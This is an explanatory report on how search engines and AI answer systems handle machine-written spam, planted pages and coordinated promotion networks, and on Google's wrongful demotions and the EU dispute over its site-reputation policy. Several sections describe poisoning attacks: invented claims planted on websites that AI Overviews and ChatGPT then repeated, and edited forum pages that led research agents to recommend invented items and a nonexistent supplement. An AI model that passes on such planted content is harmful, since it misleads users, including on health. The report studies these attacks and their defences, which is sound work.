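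There is less evidence that a judge favours text written by a related model. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the 4,000 documents that Gemini 1.5 Flash had rewritten, it did not give them higher relevance labels, and it gave slightly more low ones. But rewriting keeps the original facts. A model that writes a page from scratch may include an error that the judge would also make, and the judge would then approve it. A test based on rewritten documents can't detect this.

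Model judges also tend to be too generous. *NormasTCU* (2026) tested them on a specialised Brazilian Portuguese collection and found that they could still compare search systems on measures that reward putting relevant documents near the top, but were inadequate for comparing how many of the top ten documents were relevant. A search engine might therefore use such a judge to choose between two rankers, but shouldn't rely on it to estimate how much poor material gets through.

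### What happens when rank is the only goal

The experiments so far hold the pages still, but real publishers respond to the ranker. CHASE, the simulation by Gao and colleagues, covers six subject areas: retail, video games, books, general web questions, news and debate. Each has 20 queries with five to ten pages per query. One round has four steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the pages for each query five times in shuffled order, and the simulation averages the ranks.
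2. A statistical model looks at 25 features, such as length, headings, quotations and similarity to the query. It finds the five that best distinguish the top 10% of pages from the rest and sets a target for each, equal to the average among the winners.
3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrites about 29% of the losing pages to bring them closer to the targets. Its instructions are to preserve factual claims and invent nothing.
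4. In selected rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores every page for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The ranker never changes, and unlike publishers in the game-theory models, these publishers don't try to predict what their rivals will do. After 20 rounds, Gao and colleagues checked whether pages closer to the winning profile were also better. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.10 for general web questions, the largest drop of the six, and by only 0.02 for books.

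The features the ranker favoured were thus a weak guide to quality even before anyone optimised for them, and repeated optimisation made them weaker, as Goodhart's law predicts. To check whether rewriting alone caused the decline, the researchers also ran the simulation with randomly chosen targets. The correlation stayed almost level for retail and rose slightly for debate. For news it fell by 0.04, about a third of the fall with the real targets, so the ranker may not have caused all of the decline there.

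Quality stayed about the same in several areas and rose in retail, partly because the simulated publishers were designed to be honest and keep their facts. The pages also did not become much more alike, although the H in CHASE stands for homogenisation. Their average similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, changed by less than 0.015 in every area. The simulation suggests that competition for rank can waste effort without ruining the pages, at least over 20 rounds.

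Small errors could still accumulate. An audit by another language model found that 3.4% of the rewrites contained something invented. A page that never reached the top 10% would go through almost six rewrites in 20 rounds. If the errors were independent and were never corrected, that page would have about an 18% chance of containing something invented by the end.

In some areas, pages with features such as citations, statistics and named sources tended to rank lower after adjustment for the other features. Gao and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation. But if Google's systems had the same tendency, publishers would have a reason to remove the material that lets readers check a page.

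### Planted pages and invented facts

The BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested AI answers on the live web with a hot-dog championship he invented. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, that he was following up a tip that people could change AI tools' answers just by publishing an article on their own website. His article, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", appeared on a personal site with little traffic. The whole thing took 20 minutes, according to his *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*.

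Ray, the search consultant who forecast Google's autumn update, adds in *The AI Slop Loop* that Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews repeated the claim within 24 hours. ChatGPT also repeated it, but Claude did not. Google replied that the query fell into a "data void", a subject on which the web has little reliable information, and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such cases.

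This is a fair account of the hot-dog case. Nobody else had written about the subject, so the system had no better page to choose, and hardly anyone would have searched for it.

A lack of other sources explains Ray's own test less well. In January 2026, Ray published an AI-written article about a Google core update that had never happened, which claimed that Google approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within a day, AI Overviews reported the update as real and connected the pizza to Google's actual trouble with pizza-related searches in 2024. No other site had mentioned the update, but Google announces its core updates publicly, so the system could have checked the claim against those announcements. ChatGPT also repeated the story but warned that it did not match Google's official communications.

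Ray's site has many links from other sites and a good reputation in its field, while Germain's had few readers. The two cases suggest that a strong reputation was not necessary. But two successes don't show how often such attempts fail. If a system repeated only one planted claim in 50, a tester who kept trying could still produce a striking example.

Invented facts can also spread without anyone planning it. In 2025, Ray got an answer from Perplexity, an AI answer service, that described a "Perspective" core update in September of that year. The update did not exist, and both cited sources were AI-written posts on SEO agencies' blogs. Ray suspects that one model invented the detail and that other automated sites copied it until it appeared to have several sources. The case illustrates the danger of the narrowing that Yu and colleagues found, though here the repeated claim was false. Ray's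 own article also began to spread through feeds and scrapers, so Ray deleted it.

Ray cites a New York Times analysis in which AI Overviews were accurate 91% of the time. Ray multiplies the remaining 9% by Google's five trillion searches a year and arrives at tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces an AI Overview. The analysis also found that the linked sources did not fully support 56% of the correct answers, which may be more worrying because readers who check the sources will often be unable to confirm a correct answer.

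### Companies that rank themselves first

Germain's article imitated a common marketing technique, in which a company publishes a list of the best products in its field with its own at the top. Ray's *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?* reports that these lists had been highly effective in both ordinary results and AI answers. After unusual movement in Google's rankings in January 2026, Ray saw early signs that sites with many such lists were losing visibility.

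Ray later measured the change across 100 queries and found that AI Overviews cited self-ranking lists 38% less, according to Rijo's report. Most of the earlier citations therefore remained. This is better evidence than a single planted page because it covers many queries that customers might type. The fall does not establish that Google was penalising the lists, since AI Overviews might have begun to cite fewer pages of every kind. Comparing the lists with independent reviews on the same queries would help show which explanation is right.

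### How often AI answers cite machine-written pages

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos measured the use of machine-written sources on a larger scale. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and collected 26,266 cited pages. They could extract the text of 19,154 pages, and the detector Pangram classified 16% of these as AI-written.

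Copilot relied on machine-written pages most, at 27.8% of its sources, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. ChatGPT's figure is a share of everything it cited, including pages whose text the researchers could not extract. If those pages were machine-written at the same rate as the rest, its share would be about 10%, still far below Copilot's. The share was highest for health topics, where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

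The true figures are probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on the researchers' first test, but it missed 31% of the 105 articles they took from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same share of the AI-written pages among those cited, and never wrongly flagged a human-written one, the overall figure would rise from 16% to 23%. However, humans may have written some of the 105 articles, which would make the detector's miss rate look worse than it is.

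About 97% of the AI-written sources came from outside the 25 most-cited domains, and most domains appeared only once or twice. An AI company that reviewed those 25 domains by hand would still miss nearly all of this material. The study did not measure the pages' accuracy, so its results don't show how many of them made an answer worse.

It also can't show that AI answers favor machine-written pages. Graphite had classified 14% of the articles in Google's ordinary results as mostly AI-generated in 2025, which is close to 16%, though the queries and detectors differed. To test for this, researchers would have to compare the pages each system cited with the other pages it retrieved for the same question.

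### Enforcement at the source

Google's spam policies have covered attempts to manipulate AI answers since May 2026. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) points to a Cornell Tech paper as evidence that Google will struggle to enforce the rule at the source. That paper is probably *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), which concerns AI agents that run many searches on one question and write a long report with citations.

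AI agents that search the web and write reports often retrieve the same few discussion threads and wiki pages for related questions, even though they seem to consult a wide range of sources. Almost anyone can edit these pages. Zhang and colleagues simulated such edits on 176 questions, without posting anything online, by altering the search results that three open-source agents received. In the altered results, one of these pages also recommended something invented, such as a restaurant. Depending on the agent, 22% to 37% of the reports mentioned the invented item. In a further test on 460 questions about medical supplements, 10% of the reports recommended a compound that does not exist.

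Google's usual penalties fit this case badly because the offending text may be one comment on a large and mostly legitimate site. Demoting the whole site would also demote much useful discussion, and a notice to the owner would not reach the commenter, whom the owner does not know. The network described in *GEOHunter* was protected in the same way because it posted on established platforms. The platforms' moderators can act more precisely. After a draft of the Cornell Tech paper became public, several online communities reported that they were already targets and changed their moderation.

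Zhang and colleagues then tested defences that the agent's developer could use. The simplest was to block eight large platforms for user-written content. This stops the manipulation on those platforms but also removes honest first-hand advice. The average quality score fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers doubt that their measures capture what readers lose. This is plausible because a language model assigned the scores, and it may have given more weight to a tidy report than to an owner's experience of a product.

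Filtering out odd-looking text worked badly. Three statistical detectors, including a version of Binoculars, did only moderately better than chance, with AUROC scores between 0.62 and 0.68. The planted text was also more fluent than genuine comments, so a filter that removed the least predictable text would have discarded honest users' comments and kept the promotion. The study estimated that having a language model screen every retrieved page would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, but it did not estimate how many planted passages this would catch.

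The last defence was to look for signs of manipulation in the finished report. Reports with the planted recommendation were very similar to clean reports on the same question, and more similar than clean reports on different questions within a topic were to each other. Reports on different questions should differ, so they are a weak baseline. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better one. Still, a report changed in only one sentence will be hard to detect by overall similarity.

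The three agents in the simulation were research systems. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same test on commercial agents from OpenAI and Google because it would have required publishing false claims on the real web, which they considered unethical. They found that 12% of the citations in Gemini's research reports led to user-written pages, so false claims posted on such pages could reach those reports too.

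Checking where a claim comes from may work better than judging its style. Ray watched a paid version of ChatGPT add the names of known experts to its searches, and limit some searches to their sites, while answering a question about a Google update. This makes a planted page much less likely to be chosen, but it also shuts out knowledgeable newcomers, much as TrustRank shut out honest sites that had no links. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) recommends comparing several independent sources and looking for conflicts of interest. It also reports that one method based on the relationships between documents cut the success of some attacks by up to about 80%.

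According to the same survey, a strict filter against promotion may penalise small publishers who describe their own products honestly, while a lax one favours whoever can produce the most pages. If the walking association from the earlier example advertised its guided walks, its own website might be the only source for the dates and prices, and a system that required independent confirmation would leave them out.

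## Detection of coordinated producers instead of single pages

A promotional article can look no different from an honest one. But if 200 accounts publish such articles about one brand in the same weeks, they are probably working together, which nobody could tell from a single article. Some platforms and researchers therefore check who made a set of items and whether the makers act together, then judge the whole set at once.

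### How S-CTS groups and judges video channels

Google researchers Mathur, Liu and colleagues have designed a system of this kind for video platforms, the Scalable Cluster Termination System (S-CTS). In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, they argue that comparing new uploads with known spam no longer works because spammers with generative models can make endless versions of the same video.

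One part of S-CTS looks for clusters of channels that a single person or script probably controls. It uses signals such as upload times and how channels use the platform's programming interface, though Google keeps the details secret. Another part checks whether the channels contain mass-produced synthetic spam. S-CTS targets channels only if they meet both conditions, so related channels with original videos should pass, as should one person experimenting with an AI video tool.

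To judge the content, a first model condenses a channel's images, sound and transcripts into a short text, along with facts such as its upload rate. A language model then uses this summary to classify the channel as spam or not. Google adapts the language model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This takes little enough compute to repeat when spammers switch to a new video generator. The researchers concede that they had too little labelled data to test the system properly on recent generators such as Sora and Kling.

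S-CTS acts automatically against a channel when the model's confidence that it is spam is high enough. It approves channels that the model rates as acceptable with high confidence, and people review the rest. The researchers set the threshold for automatic action high, so that 92% to 95% of those verdicts are correct, and accept that the system will miss more spam. In the sexual content category, automatic verdicts caught only 68% of the violating channels. The researchers chose this balance because an honest creator can lose a whole channel to a false alarm, while human reviewers may still catch some of the spam in the uncertain cases.

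Automatic approvals are less reliable. In the category of shocking and gory videos that endanger children, only 72% of approvals were correct. Nobody appeals against an approval, so wrong approvals stay hidden unless the operator rechecks a sample. The researchers describe these figures as training results, so accuracy on new channels may be lower.

### The six-month results

The best-known figures for S-CTS come from an early abstract of the same paper, in which Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) reported that the system was in use at "a major Online Video Platform" and had terminated 50,000 clusters comprising 130,000 channels in six months. The full paper omits these counts, as does a revised abstract by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), which describes a system "designed for" video platforms and does not mention deployment. The Google Research profile page of Abhinav Mathur, the full paper's lead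 author, carries only the revised wording. Google may have withdrawn the figures because they were wrong or because it did not want to publish them, so they are weak evidence either way.

If the figures are right, each cluster had only 2.6 channels on average, so a decision about one cluster usually covered few channels. YouTube terminated about 12 million channels in 2025, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations*. At that rate, 130,000 would be about 2% of the total for six months. The early abstract does not name the platform, and Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* cautions that Google has not confirmed that YouTube uses S-CTS. Either way, PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* reports that after YouTube terminates one channel,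 automated systems and people look for related ones to terminate.

The revised abstract describes an evaluation on 16,250 candidate channels a week. S-CTS handled 74% of them automatically and saved over 1,100 hours of review, or about five and a half minutes for each channel it handled. Its false positive rate was below 0.05%, which would mean at most eight acceptable channels wrongly flagged each week.

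That is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures. Terminating 130,000 channels in six months means 5,000 a week, and if 95% of those decisions were correct, 250 a week would be wrong. The requirement that channels also belong to a cluster may remove most of the language model's mistakes, or the figures may come from different data. The full paper also gives an overturn rate below 1%, but that rate doesn't include wrongful terminations that owners never appealed or that were upheld on appeal.

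### SAFE, an automated investigator

Human analysts normally examine a suspicious cluster before a platform acts on it. In *The Synthetic Gap*, Mathur, Zhao and colleagues propose automating this work with the Scaled Abuse Forensics Examiner (SAFE), a team of four AI agents. The cluster agent maps the links between channels. The behaviour agent looks at devices and timing, and might report that every channel uploads within the same five seconds. The content agent checks for videos that break the platform's written policies, and for ones that violate the "spirit" of a policy without matching a known violation. A root agent assigns the work, checks the other agents' reports and decides whether the cluster is a coordinated attack.

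Jalali, Wang and colleagues (2026) have published no measured results for SAFE. In the abstract, they mention faster investigations in "early deployment results" but give no numbers. In the evaluation section, they list what they will measure, including agreement with human analysts, newly discovered kinds of abuse and time saved. Agreement with analysts would be a limited test. If analysts and SAFE rely on the same records of which channels are related, a false link could mislead both.

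Neither paper shows that Google uses S-CTS or SAFE in web search. Search Engine Journal suggested that similar methods could find networks of spam websites, which is plausible but speculative. Google has acted against networks of websites. According to its *TAG Bulletin* (2025), the company blocked 25 domains from Google News and Discover, its feed of recommended articles, because they were connected to a campaign by one Chinese firm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Deindexes Chinese Propaganda Network* describes a larger case, in which Google blocked more than a thousand imitation news sites run by four public relations firms. Both cases involved political influence campaigns. Despite the word "deindexes" in the headline, Google mentioned only News and Discover in the statement the article quotes.

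### How GEOHunter traced a network from outside

Researchers outside a platform can't see its records of devices and logins, so *GEOHunter* invented a company and paid a Chinese GEO vendor to publish two articles about it. This led to two accounts, on Bilibili and 360kuai, that were known to have published paid promotion. *GEOHunter* used a language model to pick out the names of other likely clients from the accounts' article titles, then searched for more accounts that promoted those clients. A vendor can disguise almost everything else about an article, but it has to name the client, just as the spam reviews in the Brazilian experiment had to include contact details.

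GEOHunter added an account to the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and met at least one of three conditions:

- it promoted at least two clients
- it shared a title, or a very similar one, with another account promoting the same client
- it published about a client within a day of at least two other accounts

The researchers then searched the new accounts for more clients and repeated the process until few new accounts turned up. They found 3,755 accounts on Bilibili, 360kuai and Baijiahao, and identified 466,357 apparent promotions in the 1,985 they analysed. They estimated that they had found about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts reachable by this method.

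These accounts had almost no readers, with a median of nine followers on Bilibili. They needed neither an audience nor a reputable website because AI assistants already retrieve articles from these platforms. Platforms run by an assistant's owner may work best. Baidu, for example, owns both Baijiahao and the assistant Wenxin. Among accounts that had promoted clients in the researchers' main test, assistants cited 13 of 62 on Baijiahao and four of 391 on Bilibili.

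Network accounts wrote 4.5% of the pages that nine AI assistants cited and the researchers could retrieve. Including copies on other sites and every page that names the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine news coverage. In a separate test, answers named the client 52% of the time and a leading competitor 68% of the time. Clients that published more articles were no more likely to appear in answers. The study shows that AI assistants cite the network's articles, but not that the articles change what the assistants recommend.

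The evidence that GEOHunter can exclude honest accounts is also weak. When a human annotator checked 72 accounts, 92.3% of those GEOHunter had accepted belonged to the network, and GEOHunter had found 92.3% of the network accounts in the sample. But 65 of the 72 were network accounts, so accepting all 72 would have been right 90.3% of the time. GEOHunter wrongly accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts. It also accepted 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored articles, and the researchers then excluded these outlets from their analysis. The evidence also does not show that one company controls all the accounts, since several vendors could publish in the same way.

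### Reviewing pages or clusters on the same budget

Suppose a search engine has 500 hours of reviewers' time to police a million pages. A hundred spammers and 900 honest publishers each own 1,000 of the pages. Reviewing a page takes six minutes. Reviewing a cluster takes five hours, two to read 20 pages and three to check who owns the sites. With either method, a filter selects the candidates, half of which are abusive. Reviewers recognise all the abuse but wrongly condemn 2% of the acceptable items.

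| | Page-by-page review | Cluster review |
|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 5,000 pages | 100 clusters |
| Abusive pages removed | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| Honest pages removed | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest publishers affected | Up to 50 | 1 |

Cluster review removes 20 times as many abusive pages as page-by-page review, and 98% of the pages each method removes are abusive. However, page-by-page review may wrongly remove one page from each of 50 publishers, while a mistake in cluster review removes all of one publisher's pages.

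The table assumes every cluster is correct. If 5% of the pages in each abusive cluster belonged to unrelated honest publishers, removing the 50 clusters would also remove 2,500 honest pages. The reviewers could correctly judge each cluster to be mostly spam and still miss this problem, because a sample of 20 pages would include only about one honest page.

Spammers can also split their pages into groups that look unrelated. If each spammer divided its 1,000 pages among ten such groups, the 50 condemned clusters would contain 5,000 abusive pages, only twice as many as page-by-page review removes. With 50 pages per cluster, the two methods would remove the same number.

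The amount of material a platform can remove with one decision varies widely between real networks. GEOHunter found that 116 accounts, fewer than 6% of the total, published 27.5% of all the promotions, or about 1,100 each, so a platform could remove that share by closing them. The clusters in the early S-CTS abstract averaged only 2.6 channels, though each channel may have held many videos.

Google Ads has reduced the number of reviews it needs by grouping similar images. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) started with 400 million images from a month of adverts and selected about 400,000 for a language model to review. They then copied each verdict to nearly identical images, which doubled the number of adverts labelled as violations. The process helped remove more than 15% of the views of image adverts that broke Google's policy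 on sexual content. Copying verdicts works when spammers reuse images, but it would work less well against machine-written articles.

### How hard coordination is to hide

A producer can change an article's style with one new instruction to a language model. In March 2026, a Chinese television programme exposed generative engine optimisation (GEO) services, using ranked lists of products as its example. The share of the network's Bilibili promotions with ranking titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. In early September, a campaign for a bicycle brand switched formats within days, and 71 of its 80 articles that month were not rankings. A detector trained to recognise ranked lists would have missed most of the campaign's articles that month.

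Coordination between accounts left more lasting evidence. For the median small client on Bilibili, when an account promoted the client in a given week, another account did too 61.5% of the time. When the researchers shifted the accounts' dates at random, the figure was 29.4%. Some pairs of accounts on different platforms regularly copied each other's titles, typically within about half an hour.

However, the researchers don't report that any platform was closing accounts because of these patterns, so the vendors may have had no reason to hide them. Some would be easy to disguise. A vendor could delay each copy by a few days, have a model reword the titles and use each account for only one client. By Goodhart's law, signs of coordination would also become less reliable once platforms started to punish them.

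Signals that depend on physical resources should stay useful longer. A speaker at AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, recommended that platforms rely more on phone numbers, IP addresses and internet providers as generated text becomes harder to match. But a vendor may treat accounts as disposable. Of the network accounts that started in 2025, 56% published no promotion in the last 60 days of the study. A platform that takes several months to close accounts may therefore remove many that the vendor no longer uses.

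### Honest publishers that look coordinated

Many legitimate businesses coordinate openly. Jim Louderback, a newsletter writer cited by Fstoppers, points out that an efficient media company also uses shared templates, synchronised schedules and common infrastructure. Websites can share an advertising account for ordinary reasons too.

Requiring evidence of synthetic content as well as coordination protects some of these publishers, but not all. Suppose the walking association has 30 local branches, each with its own website. The branches use the same template and language model to turn their volunteers' surveys into prose, and they publish on the first day of the month. A system that looks only for coordination and machine-written text would correctly detect both and flag the branches.

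Another danger of punishing channels for their connections is that one false link can spread a penalty to every channel the same person owns. In November 2025, YouTube banned a second channel belonging to Enderman, a technology YouTuber, because of a supposed link to a channel with three copyright strikes. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* reports that there was no apparent connection between them. Enderman also lost the main channel, which had 350,000 subscribers according to Search Engine Journal, but YouTube later reinstated it.

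AI companies can use evidence of coordination without removing any pages. GEOHunter recommends that an assistant treat pages from one cluster as a single source, so that 50 coordinated articles count as one recommendation. If the assistant grouped the walking association's branches this way, their pages would carry less weight but could still appear in its answers. A vendor would gain little from publishing the same claim through more accounts, unless it could make them look independent.

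## Wrongful demotions, appeals and disputes over Google's role

When YouTube banned Enderman's channels, their owner knew about the ban and could contest it. Many independent publishers whose Google traffic collapsed in 2023 and 2024 never learned whether Google had judged their sites unhelpful or simply preferred other sites.

### Publishers that lost their traffic

HouseFresh is a small website that reviews air purifiers. It buys the machines, tests them for weeks, and earns a 3% commission when readers buy through its links. HouseFresh (2024) reported that its daily visitors from Google had fallen from 4,000 in October 2023 to 200, most of whom had included the site's name in their search.

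PPC Land's *HouseFresh achieves notable traffic recovery after Google algorithm impacts* attributes the whole fall in the site's traffic to the helpful content update of September 2023. But HouseFresh blames a 91% loss on the core update of March 2024. If 200 visitors a day remained after that loss, the site had about 2,200 a day before it, so more than half of the original traffic had survived the first update.

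HouseFresh's best evidence of a mistake is the results for the search "best budget air purifiers". Its article had ranked second since May 2023, but after the March update it appeared far below adverts, a Quora answer from 2016, general lists from large publishers and 64 Google Shopping listings. Many of the lists recommended purifiers that cost over $1,000, which is a poor answer to a search for budget models. HouseFresh chose this example itself, so the example can't show how Google's results changed overall.

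Ready Steady Cut, a British entertainment site, lost half its traffic overnight after the September 2023 update, according to PPC Land's *EU defends big publishers spam revenue while small sites burned*. The site laid off its entire writing team of about 20 and spent $20,360 trying to recover. After following Google's recommendations for 12 months, it reported no meaningful improvement.

### Google's meeting with publishers

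On 29 October 2024, Google invited 20 independent publishers to its headquarters. Most of what is known about the discussion comes from attendees, who reported that Pandu Nayak, the engineer whose account of Google's signals appears in the antitrust record, told them "I am very very sorry for you" but could not promise that their sites would recover. Google's engineers had examined individual searches and could not explain why some good sites had fallen.

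Mike Hardaker's site, Mountain Weekly News, had lost 97% of its traffic. Hardaker reported that Danny Sullivan, then Google's public liaison for search, said the site's "content was not the issue" (Search Engine Land, *Google’s next algorithm update is coming soon*). Another attendee left believing that many sites would never recover and that traffic would never return to its level before September 2023 (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google search ranking update coming*).

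HouseFresh recovered, and by October 2025 its visibility in Google's results had passed its old peak. Gisele Navarro, its managing editor, credited "hard work and a lot of luck" and could not identify one decisive change. The site had built a popular YouTube channel, and a collaboration with the channel Linus Tech Tips led more people to search for HouseFresh by name. Navarro also credited Google's later updates and its policy on site reputation abuse, which weakened some large competitors.

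Pickr, an Australian technology site, began to recover on the first day of the August 2024 core update, according to its owner's account in Search Engine Land's *5 things that led to a Google HCU recovery* (2024). Such recoveries were unusual. Stan Ventures' *Sites Impacted by HCU See Modest Recovery, Says Glenn Gabe* reports that of the nearly 400 affected sites Gabe, a consultant, was following, only 22% gained at least 20% in traffic after the update, and almost none recovered fully. A site that had lost 90% of its traffic and then gained 20% would still have only 12% of its original traffic.

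Other sites closed before they could benefit from later updates. Healthy Framework, which reviewed dating services, announced its closure in January 2025 after losing 98% of its revenue, according to PPC Land's *One year after Google apologized to web creators at summit*.

### A mistake or a better competitor?

Google maintains that a site can fall in the rankings without having done anything wrong. Digital Thrive AI's *Google Danny Sullivan Algorithm Update Recovery Uncertain* summarises Sullivan's explanation that a core update compares a site's content afresh with everything else on the web. A good page can therefore drop out of the top ten because a better one has entered. Google can lift a manual penalty once the owner fixes the problem, but a core update imposes no penalty that it could lift.

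This argument fits core updates better than the helpful content update of September 2023. The helpful content system was then a separate classifier that could lower the ranking of a whole site, and it could misclassify a site even if no competitor had improved. Google's staff reportedly found nothing wrong with the content of several sites that had fallen. That is hard to reconcile with the sites having been correctly classified as unhelpful, though it would be compatible with a core update that ranked better pages above them.

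Google said in *August 2024 core update* (2024) that it had taken creators' feedback into account and wanted to show useful original content from small and independent sites. It also said the update should better recognise improvements that sites had made. Google thus acknowledged that its systems could miss an improvement, but did not say it had demoted good sites by mistake.

Some mistakes may have happened because Google relied too heavily on reputation. Moz, which sells SEO software, scores how well known a site's brand is. Sites that lost traffic in the helpful content updates averaged 37 on this score, while unaffected sites averaged between 50 and 52. PPC Land concludes that the algorithm measured brand power rather than content quality, but a difference in averages can't establish that, because well-known sites may also have better content on average and Moz's score is not one of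 Google's signals.

The pattern fits the earlier prediction that search engines will rely more on reputation as fluent text becomes easier to produce. An honest site that few people know will then look more like spam, even if it carefully tests products such as air purifiers.

### Why outsiders can't calculate a false positive rate

Outsiders can't calculate the false positive rate because they don't know how many acceptable sites Google judged or how many of those it wrongly demoted. Traffic records don't reveal the number of wrongful demotions, because they don't show which sites the classifier marked down.

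PPC Land's *Google hosts first Web Creator Event as publishers report 70-100% traffic losses* reports that Google chose its 20 guests from over 13,000 submissions. The number of wrongly demoted sites could be lower or higher than that, because several submissions could concern the same site, some of the sites may have deserved to fall, and many owners with a good case probably never wrote in. The 20 guests are also not a fair sample of the demoted sites, because Google selected them partly for the legitimacy of their complaints.

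Suppose Google wrongly demoted 5,000 sites. Its false positive rate would be 0.5% if it had judged a million acceptable sites, and 0.01% if it had judged 50 million. Either rate might seem low in a test of a detector, but in both cases 5,000 publishers would have lost much of their audience.

A confidential audit of demoted sites, as suggested earlier, would show what share of the demotions were mistakes. To estimate the false positive rate, the auditor would also have to estimate how many acceptable sites Google left alone.

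### Two routes to a correction

A site owner's chance of correcting a mistake depends on the kind of penalty Google imposed, because only a manual action brings a notice and a right to request reconsideration. For site reputation abuse, Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) explains that blocking the offending pages from Google's index doesn't end the penalty automatically, because the owner still has to reply to the notice. It adds that moving the pages elsewhere on the same domain may count as evasion and lead to broader penalties, but that moving them to a new domain with no established reputation is much less likely to cause trouble.

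The owner therefore knows which rule Google applied and roughly how to comply. But Google also decides the appeal. Profit's *German media group accuses Google of unfair search ranking penalties* (2025) reports that European publishers found the penalties opaque and the rules inconsistently applied. No published figures show how often reconsideration succeeds for this policy, how long it takes, or how often Google admits a mistake rather than accepting that the owner has fixed the site.

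After an algorithmic demotion, site owners have to guess what went wrong. SEO professionals told HouseFresh that it might be using the word "air" too often or writing dull titles. PPC Land's *Publisher spends 200,000 trying to recover from Google algorithm changes* reports that an Australian lifestyle publisher spent $200,000 on recovery efforts and deleted 2,000 articles on fitness and mental health, although trainers and doctors had contributed to the section. Traffic did not improve. If those articles had not caused the demotion, readers lost useful material needlessly.

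Rankings change constantly, so Google could not notify owners every time a page lost a few places, but it could limit notices to cases where a site-wide signal had removed most of a site's traffic. Spammers would receive these notices too, but they can already see when their traffic collapses. Revealing which features triggered the signal could help them evade it, so the notice could confirm only that a site-wide signal was responsible.

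Google can also rank one section of a site separately from the rest when that section seems independent of the main content or very different from it. The section then stops benefiting from the site's reputation, and its traffic may fall. Google does not call this a demotion or a finding that the owner broke a rule, so the procedure for contesting manual actions doesn't cover it.

### The European dispute over site reputation

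Large publishers challenged Google more successfully because they could take a specific policy to a regulator. Many had built profitable sections outside their usual subjects, often with commercial partners. HouseFresh reports that Forbes published thousands of articles about cats and dogs to support a pet insurance section that received an estimated 1.1 million visits a month. Lars Lofgren, a content strategist, estimated that Forbes Marketplace, the business behind many such pages, made $300–400 million a year. A week after Lofgren published this estimate in September 2024, the Forbes Advisor section lost rankings across 1.7 million searches.

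In April 2025, the German media company ActMeraki complained to the European Commission about Google's policy on site reputation abuse. In the same week, three associations of European newspaper, magazine and other publishers wrote a joint letter accusing Google of using its dominance to favour its own services over competitors. Publishers in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain reported that their rankings had fallen sharply.

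The European Commission opened an investigation into Google on 13 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest technology platforms treat the businesses that depend on them. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, was concerned that Google was not treating news publishers fairly and without discrimination, according to AFP's *EU probes Google over news site rankings despite Trump threats* (2025). A breach could cost Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

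The publishers mainly argue that sponsored articles and affiliate reviews are a normal way to pay for journalism. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that a manual action can remove such a section from search almost overnight. Google replied in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* that a site must not be able to pay for a better ranking. It argued that if a payday lender pays a respected publisher to host its pages, readers think they are dealing with the publisher. Google added that a German court had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied.

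The payday lender is an easy case, but sponsored or affiliate sections are harder to judge when a publisher helps produce them and readers may value them. The dispute is then about who should benefit from the publisher's reputation. A court's approval of the general policy doesn't settle whether Google applied it fairly to each section.

Small publishers had reasons to support Google here. Lofgren, usually a critic of the company, argued that the Commission was protecting the income of large media groups while ignoring the independent sites that lost their traffic in 2023. Navarro's account of HouseFresh's recovery gives this argument some support, so a penalty that costs one honest publisher its income may help another reach readers.

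### What changed in August 2026

Google offered the Commission changes to its spam policy in the spring of 2026, and interested parties had until mid-May to comment, according to The Star's *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). Since 30 August, manual actions under the policy have not affected the search results shown in the European Economic Area. Google still notifies the site's owner and may separate the affected section so that, over time, it ranks independently. After a reconsideration request, eligible sites can also take the dispute to a mediator outside Google, who would normally help the two sides agree but could not impose a decision.

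Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman welcomed "the repeal of this policy", while Google called the change an adjustment to its enforcement. Google kept the policy, but European searchers no longer see its harshest effect. The Commission said it would monitor the new arrangement, and Reuters did not report that the Commission had closed the case.

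In *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, Rijo (2026) points out that separation may have much the same effect as demotion for a section that ranks well only because of its host. Suppose a newspaper's coupon section ranks third with the newspaper's reputation and would rank fifteenth without it. Separation would move it to fifteenth, and a manual action might move it to eightieth. Few people would see it in either position, because even fifteenth is on the second page of results.

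The difference between separation and a manual action matters more when Google makes a mistake. If a good cooking section ranks third and would rank eighth on its own merits, it drops five places under separation but could lose nearly all its visitors under a manual action. Separation can still be unfair if the section's own writers helped build the newspaper's reputation.

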